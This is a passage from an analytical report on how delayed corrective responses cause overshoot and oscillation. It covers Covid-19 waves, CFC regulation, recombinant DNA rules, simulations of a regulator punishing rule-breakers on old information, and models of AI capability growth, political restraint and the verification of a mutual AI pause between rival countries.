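The model produces lasting waves only when R₀ lies between two values, a range known as an endemic bubble. Suppose precautions multiply transmission by 1/(1 + 10y), where y is the infected fraction of the population, so they halve transmission when a tenth of the population is infected. With a delay of 3.5 infectious periods, the steady level of infection is unstable for R₀ between about 2.4 and 5.6. The response is weak below that range because few people are infected, while above it so many are infected that the shortage of new people to infect steadies the epidemic. With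 a delay of 3 infectious periods, no value of R₀ produces lasting waves.

The model shows that delayed caution can cause waves of infection, but it assumes that people can catch the disease again as soon as they recover, and LeBlanc doesn't compare the model with data.

Governments can also produce waves of infection deliberately. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published simulations in which Britain imposed restrictions when weekly Covid-19 admissions to intensive care passed 100 and lifted them when admissions fell below 50. Infections rose again each time the restrictions were lifted, and the restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time. The two thresholds would produce a cycle even if the government had admissions data instantly, but longer delays let admissions rise further above 100 before the restrictions work.

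The first wave of Covid-19 gives the clearest evidence of overshoot. In March 2020, infections in Britain were doubling roughly every three days, and deaths followed infection by about three weeks. If a government waited for deaths to rise before acting, infections would therefore have doubled about seven times in the meantime, roughly a 128-fold increase. In 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 (48 per cent) of the deaths in England's first wave.

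Later waves are harder to interpret. Weitz, Park, Eksin and Dushoff (2020) modelled people who became more cautious as deaths rose. Because deaths lag behind infections, their simulated epidemics often peaked and then levelled off, declined slowly or oscillated. Many American states had similar long plateaus. But records of people's movements showed that they usually began to move around more before deaths had peaked, when the simplest version of the model predicted growing caution. The team had to add fatigue and lasting changes in habits to account for this.

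Four possible causes of a new wave need separating: relaxed restraint, a new variant, the season, and waning immunity.

| Wave | Restrictions | New variant | Season | Waning immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, June–July 2020 | Eased in May | No major one | Summer heat, which keeps people indoors | Too early |
| England, September–November 2020 | Eased over the summer | No major one | Autumn | Too early |
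| England, December 2020–January 2021 | Eased on 2 December | Alpha | Winter | Probably minor |
| England, March–April 2022 | Last legal rules ended on 24 February | Omicron BA.2 | Spring | Yes |
| England, June–July 2022 | No legal rules left to ease | Omicron BA.4 and BA.5 | Summer | Yes |

Waning immunity can't explain the waves of 2020, because few people had been infected. Immunity also waned slowly at first. The SIREN study of English hospital staff found that an earlier infection reduced the risk of another by 84 per cent over about seven months.

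Texas responded late to rising COVID-19 cases in 2020. Its bars reopened on 22 May, and the governor closed them again on 26 June and required masks from early July. Reported cases rose from about 1,000 a day in late May to about 10,000 a day in mid-July, then fell. This was one complete oscillation, with about a month between the start of the rise and the correction. People may also have become more careful before the rules changed, which would make the actual delay shorter.

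In England that autumn, most of the delay came after the problem had been recognised. On 21 September, the government's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown, but the national lockdown did not begin until 5 November, more than six weeks later. Over that period, the share of people infected rose from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 90.

The next English wave had a different main cause, the Alpha variant. The November lockdown was strong enough to reduce older variants but too weak to stop Alpha from spreading. Lifting the restrictions on 2 December made matters worse, but Alpha would have needed a stronger response anyway.

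The Covid-19 waves of 2022 are the best evidence that epidemics can rise and fall without a government tightening and loosening its rules. England had no domestic legal restrictions left, yet infections peaked in spring, at about 1 in 13 people, and again in July. New variants and waning immunity made more people susceptible, and each wave ended as those people became immune. Voluntary caution may have contributed, but it was much weaker than in 2020.

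Easing restrictions did not always bring the infection straight back. Melbourne stayed in lockdown for 112 days in 2020, until the state of Victoria was recording no new cases, and then reopened without an immediate new wave. An epidemic can't regrow from zero as long as the borders keep new cases out. The weed equation doesn't allow for this, because in it a small remainder always grows back.

### The ozone layer

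Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Production of the two main ones grew by more than 10 per cent a year in the 1960s and early 1970s, doubling in less than seven years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

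| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol cans |
| 1985 | British scientists report large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires CFC use to fall by half |
| Late 1980s | CFC emissions peak |
| 1990 and 1992 | Governments replace the halving with a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries |
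| Late 1990s to about 2000 | Ozone-destroying chlorine peaks in the stratosphere |
| About 2040 to 2066 | Ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level, last of all over Antarctica |

The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and stratospheric levels peaked about ten years after emissions did. The lag between those peaks is partly the time air takes to rise, but it also exists because CFCs accumulate. One of the main CFCs lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and the other about 100, so the amount there kept growing until emissions had fallen to a small fraction of their peak.

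Emissions made one partial swing. CFC production fell after 1974 as consumers and regulators turned against aerosol cans, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew, and by about 1987 was back near its earlier level. Alarm faded in the meantime, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The ozone hole over Antarctica was discovered the following year. The aerosol bans stayed in force but covered too few uses, so this was hardly a cycle of tightening and loosening controls.

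Ozone policy did not oscillate after 1987, despite a delay of decades, and the reservoir model suggests why. The reservoir's keeper could add water as well as drain it, and had reason to add more whenever the level fell too low, whereas nobody needed to put CFCs back into the atmosphere. The target was zero emissions, and emissions can't go below zero, so late information could not lead governments to overcorrect in the same way. By the time the ozone layer began to recover, manufacturers had also developed substitutes, which removed much of the pressure to relax the rules.

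In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though production should have ended by then under the Montreal Protocol. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped sharply by 2019. This correction took about seven years and left the treaty's rules unchanged. Many of the substitutes for CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well.

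The ozone layer can recover from the overshoot, but the harm was permanent for people who developed skin cancer from the additional ultraviolet light.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, about a year after the first such experiments with bacteria, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The pause was voluntary, but scientists generally complied. This case is the closest of the four to the AI pauses of 2026.

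About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended that most of the work resume under safety precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments remain off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments, and banned others. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought the guidelines insufficient and halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT from July 1976 until February 1977.

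Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. The NIH then relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of precautions.

The rules for ordinary recombinant DNA work tightened sharply and then relaxed over a long period, but they did not oscillate. In an oscillation, the relaxation would have gone too far, harm would have appeared, and the rules would have tightened again, and none of this happened. Three decades later, in 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make viruses such as influenza more dangerous, but it was responding to a different hazard.

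Learning explains the record better than overcorrection does. The scientists of 1974 were responding to a harm they couldn't rule out but had not observed. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. In 1979, an NIH team reported that mice exposed to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus had a far lower risk of infection than mice exposed to the virus itself. Taking precautions against a possible harm and lifting them once evidence suggests the risk is low is not overcorrection, even if the precautions turn out to have been unnecessary.

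Interests as well as evidence influenced the decision to relax the rules. Scientists wanted to avoid legislation, and companies had seen commercial prospects, especially after bacteria produced human insulin in 1978. The historian Susan Wright has argued that such interests shaped the scientific consensus about safety. She may be right about the motives, but no epidemic is known to have come from genetic engineering since then, which suggests that the relaxed rules were adequate for the hazards people had feared in 1974. It is weaker evidence on whether the decision was sound given what people knew in 1979.

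### Delay or repeated shocks

| | Economic policy | Covid-19 | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity controlled | Output and employment, relative to a target | Infections | Ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere | Risk from modified organisms |
| Growth without correction | None sustained; in Modigliani's model, a shock fades within about three years | Doubling about every 3 days in March 2020 | CFC production grew by over 10 per cent a year until 1974 | Experiments spread quickly, but the risk itself had no measure |
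| Delay | Perhaps 16 months from money growth to business activity, a disputed figure | About 3 weeks from infection to death, plus up to 6 weeks to decide | 13 years from warning to treaty, then about 10 from peak emissions to peak chlorine | About 1 year from first experiments to pause, before any known harm |
| Could the damage be undone? | Mostly, though not the lost income | Not the deaths | Yes for the ozone, over decades; not the cancers | None known |
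| What happened | Repeated swings, with delay one possible cause | Overshoot, then waves with several causes | Overshoot and slow recovery | Early restraint, then relaxation |

The two cases with repeated swings are also the two that had repeated shocks, which makes it hard to attribute the swings to delay. Random shocks can produce swings without any late correction. In 1927 the statistician Udny Yule described a pendulum that boys pelt with peas. Left alone, it would come to rest, but the peas keep it swinging at close to its natural rhythm. In the same year, the economist Eugen Slutsky added up random numbers from a state lottery in overlapping groups and obtained a curve very like Britain's nineteenth-century business cycle.

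A delayed correction that is too weak to sustain a cycle can still do harm when disturbances keep arriving. If storms keep hitting the reservoir whose correction is delayed by six months, its swings never die away, and they tend to have a period near 28 months. Because the storms keep the swings going and the delay shapes their timing, a particular swing may have no single cause, although a shorter delay would still have made the swings smaller.

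When control succeeds, its effect is hard to see in the records. If a keeper opens the sluice at exactly the right time in every storm, the records show widely varying drainage and a constant water level, so the sluice appears to have no effect on the level. Modigliani noted a similar problem in comparisons between countries. Those that suffer larger shocks may have both a more active monetary policy and a less stable economy, even if the policy helps.

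More data of the same kind will not show whether late correction caused the cycles, but independent dates for the shocks can help. Genetic sequencing provided one when it identified Alpha before infections surged across England. Periods without the correction, such as the summer of 2022 in England, can also help. The strongest test would compare places with different delays, because a cycle caused by late correction should lengthen with the delay. In the reservoir, the cycle lasts about four times as long as the delay. Covid-19 is the most promising of the four cases for this test because it reached hundreds of regions at about the same time. However, the regions that responded late also differed from the others in wealth, crowding and travel, and new variants soon reached all of them.

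## Simulations of a regulator that acts on old information

A simulation can run one society many times and change only the delay, a comparison that Covid-19 records can't provide for any region. Igor Itkin, an independent researcher in Tel Aviv, ran such a simulation in 2026 with a regulator that punishes rule-breaking based on old reports. The agents in his model adjust their behaviour to the risk of punishment, whereas the water in the reservoir did not react to the keeper's methods.

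### Rule-breaking and an old alarm

The model begins with one equation:

x′(t) = x(t) · (1 − x(t)) · [a − C · p(x(t − T))]

Here x is the share of agents who break the rules. An agent who breaks them gains a, and loses C if punished. The probability of punishment, p, depends on the share of rule-breakers at an earlier time, t − T. The expression in square brackets is the expected profit from breaking the rules. Rule-breaking spreads while this profit is positive and shrinks while it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) represents imitation. Behaviour changes fastest when the population is evenly split, and not at all when everyone behaves alike, because there is nobody different to copy.

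The response function p is S-shaped:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − h)))

The threshold h is the share of the population breaking the rules at which the probability of punishment reaches one half, and the sharpness k is how abruptly the regulator moves from tolerance to punishment. Itkin's worked example uses a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and h = 0.72. With these values, the regulator punishes 10 per cent of rule-breakers when half the population breaks the rules, and 86 per cent when nine-tenths do.

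Rule-breaking is steady when the expected punishment equals the gain, which happens when the probability of punishment is p = a/C. In the example, this probability is 2/7, or 29 per cent. The regulator reaches it when 63 per cent of agents break the rules, so that is the steady level of rule-breaking.

### The critical delay

Close to this steady share, which we can call x*, the model reduces to the reservoir equation. The gain is C · x*(1 − x*) multiplied by the slope of the S-curve at x*. The curve's slope there is 2.04, which gives a gain of 3.34. The reservoir became unstable when gain times delay exceeded π/2, so the critical delay here is 1.57/3.34, or about 0.47. In full, the formula is

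critical delay = π / (2 · k · a · x*(1 − x*) · (1 − a/C))

The example has no unit of time, but the delay can be compared with how fast rule-breaking grows. Without punishment, rule-breaking in a mostly obedient population would double every 0.35 time units, so the critical delay is about 1.4 doubling times. For a practice that doubled every four months, that would be a little over five months.

The first row of the table is Itkin's example, and the others apply his formula after changing one number.

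| Setting changed | Steady share of rule-breakers | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.47 |
| Sharpness 5 instead of 10 | 54% | 0.88 |
| Sharpness 20 instead of 10 | 67% | 0.25 |
| Penalty 20 instead of 7 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Threshold 0.30 instead of 0.72 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Gain from rule-breaking 5 instead of 2 | 81% | 0.72 |

A sharper response shortens the critical delay because it raises the gain. When the response curve is steep, a small difference in an old reading produces a large change in the risk of punishment, and agents keep reacting to that risk after the situation has changed.

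Itkin describes a dilemma between sharp responses, which are decisive but fragile, and gradual ones, which are resilient but slow. In his example, the gradual response also leaves less rule-breaking, because it punishes some people well before rule-breaking reaches the threshold. It has this advantage only when punishing less than half of all violations is enough to keep rule-breaking at equilibrium. A heavier penalty also reduces rule-breaking, but it shortens the critical delay. A lower threshold reduces rule-breaking and lengthens the critical delay, because rule-breakers are then too rare for imitation to spread rule-breaking quickly.

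The last row contradicts Itkin's remark that, as long as the gain from rule-breaking is smaller than the penalty, the critical delay falls as the gain rises. By his formula, this holds in this example only up to a gain of about 3. Beyond that, so many agents already break the rules that few remain to switch, and the critical delay rises.

### Bounded swings can still be large

Itkin's proof is useful mainly because it shows that the swings grow gradually as the delay passes its critical value. That the swings stay bounded is less informative, since x is a share and must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. If the growth were not gradual, a regulator slightly past the critical delay could jump straight into large swings, which might continue even after it shortened the delay again. Which case applies depends on the sign of a single coefficient. Itkin shows that the coefficient is negative, so the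 growth is gradual, for every S-curve of this family that has a steady share between 0 and 1. He also checked this numerically over a grid of 54,000 combinations of settings.

The proof covers only delays just past the critical one. An on-off regulator, like the reservoir keeper who always drained or filled at the maximum rate, illustrates what can happen at longer delays. This regulator punishes every rule-breaker when its old reading is above 72 per cent and nobody when the reading is below. With Itkin's values for a and C, the share of rule-breakers swings between 20 and 87 per cent at a delay of 0.47, and between 2 and 95 per cent at a delay of 1. Both swings are bounded in the mathematical sense, although in the second, society alternates between almost complete obedience and almost complete defiance.

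### Agents that ignore, react or learn

The equation assumes a well-mixed population. Itkin also simulated 240 agents in six communities, with many links inside each community and few between them. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Bolder behaviour brings a larger reward, especially if the agent's neighbours are bold, but also a larger penalty if it is punished. The regulator averages all the agents' behaviour into an alarm signal, giving more weight to more visible agents. It then sets the risk of punishment according to the level of that signal some number of steps earlier.

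Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents ignore the regulator and choose at random with constant probabilities (65 per cent loyal, 27 per cent moderate, 8 per cent radical). Reactive agents follow a simple rule based on the old alarm, their neighbours and whether they were just punished, and they remember nothing earlier. Learning agents use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how well each action has worked in each situation and usually picks the best.

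He ran each combination of agent and delay 50 times with different random numbers. He labelled a run a "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40 per cent at any moment in its second half. Despite the name, these runs showed large swings above 40 per cent rather than unbounded growth. The radical share averaged no more than 30 per cent over the second half of any of them.

| Delay (steps) | Runaways, fixed agents | Runaways, reactive agents | Runaways, learning agents |
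|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The runs with reactive agents are the clearest evidence that delay alone can destabilise a society of this kind. Without delay, all 50 runs were stable. At a delay of two steps, 90 per cent were still stable, but at three steps 62 per cent were runaways. Reactive agents become bolder whenever the alarm is low. By the time the regulator responds to their boldness, many have already gained from it, and the late punishment makes them all less bold at the same time.

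The fixed agents are a control group, not a model for policy. Punishment doesn't affect their behaviour, so it can't cause swings. A regulator that everyone ignores would avoid swings for the same trivial reason.

With no delay, only about 42 per cent of runs with learning agents were stable, fewer than with reactive agents, but learning agents did better at every delay Itkin tested. He had thought the opposite result more natural, since agents that learn might exploit a slow regulator more skilfully. He attributes the result to the learning agents' estimates, which still reflect past punishments and so keep the agents from taking advantage of every quiet period.

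In one of his own checks, he halved and doubled the speed of learning and varied the weight on future rewards, and the runaway rate at a delay of 20 stayed between 65 and 75 per cent. This casts some doubt on memory as the cause, because agents that replaced old experience faster should then have been less stable. He also tried only one reactive rule. The reactive agents may have done badly because that rule responds strongly, in which case a gentler rule without memory might do as well as learning. A fair test would match the two kinds of agent for how strongly they respond and let only their memory differ.

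The ranking stayed the same under other changes. On a denser network, reactive agents were runaways in every run once the delay reached eight steps, and learning agents were runaways in 77 per cent of runs at a delay of 20. The percentages depend heavily on setting the line at 40 per cent. At a delay of 20, the rate for reactive agents was 100 per cent with the line at 30 per cent and 64 per cent with it at 50.

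### Sharpness and a regulator that learns

To test the effect of a sharper response, Itkin held the delay at 15 steps and used learning agents.

| Sharpness k | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable runs | 70% | 56% | 40% | 26% | 26% | 24% | 20% | 24% |
| Runaways | 16% | 20% | 28% | 52% | 60% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

Most of the loss of stability occurs by a sharpness of 10, above which the regulator is close to an on-off switch. Only 46 per cent of a separate set of runs with a sharpness of 20 and no delay were stable. A gentle regulator with information 15 steps old therefore kept these agents steadier than a sharp regulator with current information, although it had more runaways (16 per cent against 10).

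The equation has an exact boundary between stability and swings, but in the simulation with learning agents, stability declines gradually. Itkin attributes this to the agents' random choices, the option of moderate behaviour, and a network that keeps them from acting in unison. He warns that swings in a real institution near its limit might worsen slowly and look like ordinary fluctuation.

In a final, exploratory experiment, the regulator also learned. It could choose among six levels of force, from none to two and a half times the usual level, and it tried to keep both radical behaviour and its own use of force low. With a delay of six steps, runaways fell from 32 to 20 per cent of runs, while milder oscillations rose from 32 to 40 per cent. Itkin suggests that such a regulator might make severe failures milder.

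The evidence for this is thin. With 50 runs on each side, the 12-point improvement has a margin of error of about 17 points. The learning regulator could also use more force than the one it replaced, so any real improvement might come from the extra force. Itkin also reports a small flaw in the procedure, which is that the regulator's learning step used the current alarm instead of the delayed one.

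### Late information and wrong information

Real regulators also make mistakes about whom to punish. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulates 240 learning agents, each assigned to post harmless, productive or dangerous content. The regulator sees only the labels that an imperfect classifier assigns. When the classifier labels an agent dangerous, the regulator punishes that agent more heavily if it is one of the few "bridge" agents who connect separate communities.

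Itkin expected frequent false alarms to make the system unstable at shorter delays, but they did not. He ran 1,400 simulations covering seven delays and four patterns of error. Whether the classifier was perfect or poor, about 6 per cent of runs were runaways at delays of up to four steps, 16 per cent at six and 30 per cent at eight. He measured the harm from errors with a separate score that combines missed dangers and wrongly suppressed productive posts at the bridges with the cost of enforcement. Frequent false alarms raised this score from about 0.04 to 0.09, and the increase was similar at every delay. Itkin concludes that delay and error are independent problems, so fixing one will not fix the other.

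The design of Itkin's model makes independence very likely from the start. The alarm averages what agents actually did and doesn't use the classifier's labels. Errors only change how heavily the regulator punishes particular agents, most of all the 12 per cent who are bridges. In practice, an agency often judges how serious a problem has become from the same faulty reports it uses to identify offenders. If false positives raised the alarm, they could change both the steady level and the gain. *Stochasticity and Time Delays in Evolutionary Games* (2011) studied a different kind of noise, the chance events in a finite population. In two of its three models, delay and chance together produced a stable cycle around the equilibrium. Itkin's result is sound for his design, but it gives little reason to expect independence elsewhere.

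Another experiment in the same paper shows how a regulator can learn the wrong policy from an incomplete measure of success. The regulator adjusted how severely it treated suspicious bridge agents. It settled on about one and a half times the normal severity at delays of 0, 6 and 14 steps, whether the classifier was good or bad. Its measure of success counted false labels but left out the harm of punishing those falsely labelled. Greater severity could not change the number of false labels, so the measure included only the benefit of being severe.

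### Models in which delay does no harm

Itkin acknowledges that delay does not destabilise every model of this family. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* (Alboszta and Miękisz, 2004) showed that the effect of a delay depends heavily on where it enters the model. In a game where a player earns one point for meeting someone who plays the other strategy, and nothing for meeting someone who plays the same one, the population balances when half play each.

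In their first version, players imitate whichever strategy earned more some time ago. The formula they cite from Tao and Wang (1997) implies that the balance becomes unstable in continuous time once the delay exceeds π (about 3.1) time units. In the second version, success determines how many offspring a player has, and the offspring join the game only after a delay. The balance is then stable for any length of delay.

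The two versions differ in what the old information controls. Under imitation, it sets the direction and speed of change, and the population keeps moving in that direction until newer information arrives. With delayed offspring, it sets only the mix of newcomers. That mix is always nearer to the balance than the population was when the parents played, and never past it, so the population can approach the balance without overshooting. An inspectorate whose fines keep pushing firms in one direction until its reports change resembles the first version, as does Itkin's regulator. An office that uses old figures to decide the mix of new licences, while earlier ones expire at a steady rate, is closer to the second. In some fuller models of births and deaths, however, a long enough delay before maturity does destabilise the population.

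Iijima (2012), as Itkin summarises it, describes a class of discrete-time models in which the equilibrium stays stable at any delay. *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* found that in games where it pays to do the opposite of others, a small probability of receiving old information can stabilise the equilibrium, while a large probability can destabilise it. A likely reason is that players who all have the same current information switch at once and overshoot, but if a few have old information, they switch later and the changes are more spread out.

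Whether delay causes oscillation can also depend on which relationship it affects. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity* that delay in interactions between two species changed only how long cooperation took to settle, while a long enough delay in interactions within a species produced oscillation. Miȩkisz and Bodnar (2021) report in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* that when the delay differs between strategies, it can change the mix of strategies the population settles into. A regulator that took longer to punish one kind of violation than another might therefore end up with a different mix of violations, without any oscillation to reveal the cause.

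The spread of the delay matters too. Itkin cites work by Ben-Khalifa and colleagues (2018) in which the threshold depended on whether the delay was fixed or varied, and on how it varied. His own example obeys the reservoir equation near its steady share, so it can show the size of the effect. With a pure delay, the limit is 0.47. If the same average delay consisted of three equal lags, the limit would be 0.80. With two equal lags it would be 1.20, and with a single lag there would be no limit.

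### What the model leaves out

Itkin calls his equation "a caricature, not a forecast". He did not fit the gains, penalties or sharpness to any real regulator, and a step in the simulation has no fixed length. A delay of three steps means only that an agent can change its behaviour three times before the regulator responds to the first change. Three steps would take nine months for firms that revise their plans every quarter, and might take an afternoon for an online platform's users. The comparison between types of agent is more useful than the number of steps, since it suggests measuring a regulator's delay against how quickly the people it regulates can adapt.

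The one calibrated model Itkin cites is about content moderation. By his account, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that removing illegal posts from social media had a negligible effect once the delay exceeded roughly two weeks. Delay made the correction ineffective rather than causing the oscillation seen in Itkin's simulations, and this may be the more common failure.

Itkin's agents don't lobby, hide their conduct or plan around the regulator's delay. The regulator never changes its threshold, and the model includes no public that could grow alarmed or lose interest. These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Firms that anticipated late punishment might exploit the delay more than the reactive agents did, or they might hold back because they expected to be punished eventually.

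For technology, the model's most important omission is growth in the gain from breaking the rules. Rule-breaking can spread to the whole population, but the gain stays fixed at 2, whereas a more capable technology would probably make ignoring the rules more profitable. In the worked example, a steady share exists only while the gain is below about 6.6, because the penalty is 7 and the regulator never punishes quite every violation. If the gain doubled at regular intervals, it would exceed 6.6 in less than two doublings. Rule-breakers would then gain more than they lost on average, even under the strictest enforcement the regulator could apply, and shortening the delay would make no difference.

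## Models of AI capability and political restraint

Itkin's model keeps the reward for breaking the rules constant, but a model of AI also has to let capability grow. Few researchers have combined that growth with a political response. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulation would achieve, and notes that existing models mostly describe winner-takes-all races. Several models from 2026 go further, and most of them include a delay. A delay in the political response lets capability overshoot, while a delay in AI research slows capability down.

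### From capability to regulation

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (Petillo and colleagues, June 2026) describes the model closest to this report's question. The model comes from AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, and has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. The middle layer, Perception, contains the present harms and fears of future harms that these forces produce. The top layer, Response, contains the public concern, activism and industry influence that shape regulation, which limits development in the bottom layer.

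Four sets of feedback loops run through the layers. Capability growth reinforces itself because better AI gives researchers better tools and attracts investment. Safety research benefits from the same tools and from having more advanced systems to study, but with every advance there is also more to control. As control weakens and the public suffers more harm, grievance grows and leads to regulation. Activists speed up the shift from grievance to regulation, and vested interests obstruct it. This obstruction can reinforce itself, since an economy that depends on AI supplies more money for lobbying against a pause.

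Petillo and colleagues conclude that pressure for regulation weakens and is delayed at every step. If there are five steps, and each takes three months and passes on 80 per cent of the pressure, only about a third of the original pressure reaches the regulator, 15 months late. They recommend shortening or skipping steps, for example through transparency laws that help governments respond faster to incidents. They consider it even more important to amplify the pressure, which could happen if the public reacts strongly to an incident or politicians act before voters demand it.

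Petillo and colleagues acknowledge that the model's results depend entirely on its assumptions, many of which are uncertain and controversial. When a run produced an implausible outcome, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. That is a reasonable way to find gaps in their thinking, but it means that a plausible curve is not evidence for the model's structure. The team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would show whether the results depend on precise settings. The model also replaces irregular, headline-making accidents with a smooth incident rate, so its political response is probably steadier than a real one. The team regards the model mainly as an educational resource and a guide to further research.

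### A limiter that responds late

A much smaller model by the same team is simple enough to analyse by hand. A capacity grows by itself, and a limiter grows in response to the gap between the two. Petillo and colleagues report that capacity keeps growing exponentially if the gap adds to the limiter more slowly than it adds to capacity. Growth is linear if the two rates are equal, and capacity levels off if the limiter's rate is higher. The following equations are a reconstruction from that description, and they reproduce all three results:

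K′ = a(K − L) and L′ = c(K − L)

K is capability, L is restraint, a is the growth rate and c is the strength of the response. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap, G = K − L, changes at a rate of (a − c)G, so it closes only if c exceeds a. In that case, if capability starts at 1 and restraint at zero, capability levels off at c/(c − a). This level is 2 when c is twice a, but 11 when c is only 1.1 times a. The model has no danger threshold, so capability may level off well above a safe level.

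This small model has no delay. If restraint instead responds to the gap as it was a time T earlier, the equation becomes

G′(t) = a · G(t) − c · G(t − T)

This is the equation for the water weed in the reservoir. A response stronger than growth is therefore no longer enough. The delay must also stay below the critical delay, which is always less than 1/a.

The next table shows what happens before growth first stops. Without restraint, capability doubles every four months. We assume that c is twice a and that restraint starts at zero. The last column gives the restraint that the government has decided on but that hasn't taken effect yet, as a percentage of the restraint in force.

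| Delay | Growth first stops in | Capability by then, as a multiple of the start | Restraint still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never quite stops | Approaches 2 | None |
| 2 months | Month 8 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 4 months | Month 10 | 3.5 | 42% |
| 6 months | Month 15 | 6.3 | 68% |
| 12 months | Month 42 | 170 | 99% |

The delay lets capability climb further before it stops, and the measures still on their way then push restraint well past the level that stopped it. In these equations, the extra restraint makes capability fall. Real AI systems don't vanish when rules tighten, so capability would more likely rise in steps, standing still until the government relaxed the rules and then growing until the next late response.

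The table is also relevant to the advice to add gain. With a 12-month delay, raising c from twice a to eight times a stops growth in month 18 instead of month 42, at 14 times the starting capability instead of 170. But at that point the restraint still to come is more than six times the restraint in force. A government that fears irreversible harm might accept that overcorrection. Shortening the delay from 12 months to 6 avoids most of it and stops capability growth at a lower level, so speed deserves a higher priority than Petillo and colleagues give it.

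### A pause with a shrinking margin

Suppose two rival countries do agree to stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how quickly each must detect and answer a secret advance by the other. In his model, capability runs from 0, when AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when they surpass human scientists in every field. It grows according to

F′ = φ(F) · (xK)^½

In this equation F is capability, K is now the total amount of computing power, and x is the share used for capability research. The factor φ is research productivity, which rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI speeds up AI research. Computing power doubles every six months, but the square root represents diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only every twelve months. At full speed, covering the whole scale takes 18 months, and the first half takes about 15 of them.

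The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by absorbing what the leader has discovered. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to absorb as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. Under a mutual pause, neither country's capability changes, but both keep adding computing power. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and needs less time.

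| Months into the pause when the secret programme starts | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the follower catches up | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

The leader can keep its lead only if it can detect the programme and restart its own in less than the catch-up time. An inspection system that needs ten months to find a violation is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Anyone watching only capability would see no change, because the gap between the countries stays the same throughout.

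Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep such an agreement. In his example, a country gains 2.5 units from a mutual pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. As the catch-up time shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. Both conditions can be met only while the available response time is at least 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9.

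| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, so the agreement can't begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

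These dates depend on chosen payoffs and on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also assume that being overtaken during the pause is itself a decisive loss, yet in Gan's own simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower races still reaches the final milestone first. The 32 per cent detection threshold is also low. It removes the incentive to cheat, but about two-thirds of actual attempts would still succeed. The more robust result is that, unless an agreement also limits computing power, each month of a pause in capability leaves less time to respond.

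*AI Breakout Time* proposes a rule that fits this problem. The limit on permitted AI would depend on how long a well-funded team would need to get from that limit to gravely dangerous capabilities, and regulators could lower the limit as that time shrank. The accumulated computing power also has a benefit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that, when there is a single regulated laboratory, waiting lets it follow the normal development schedule with a small share of its enlarged computing power and use the rest to build protection.

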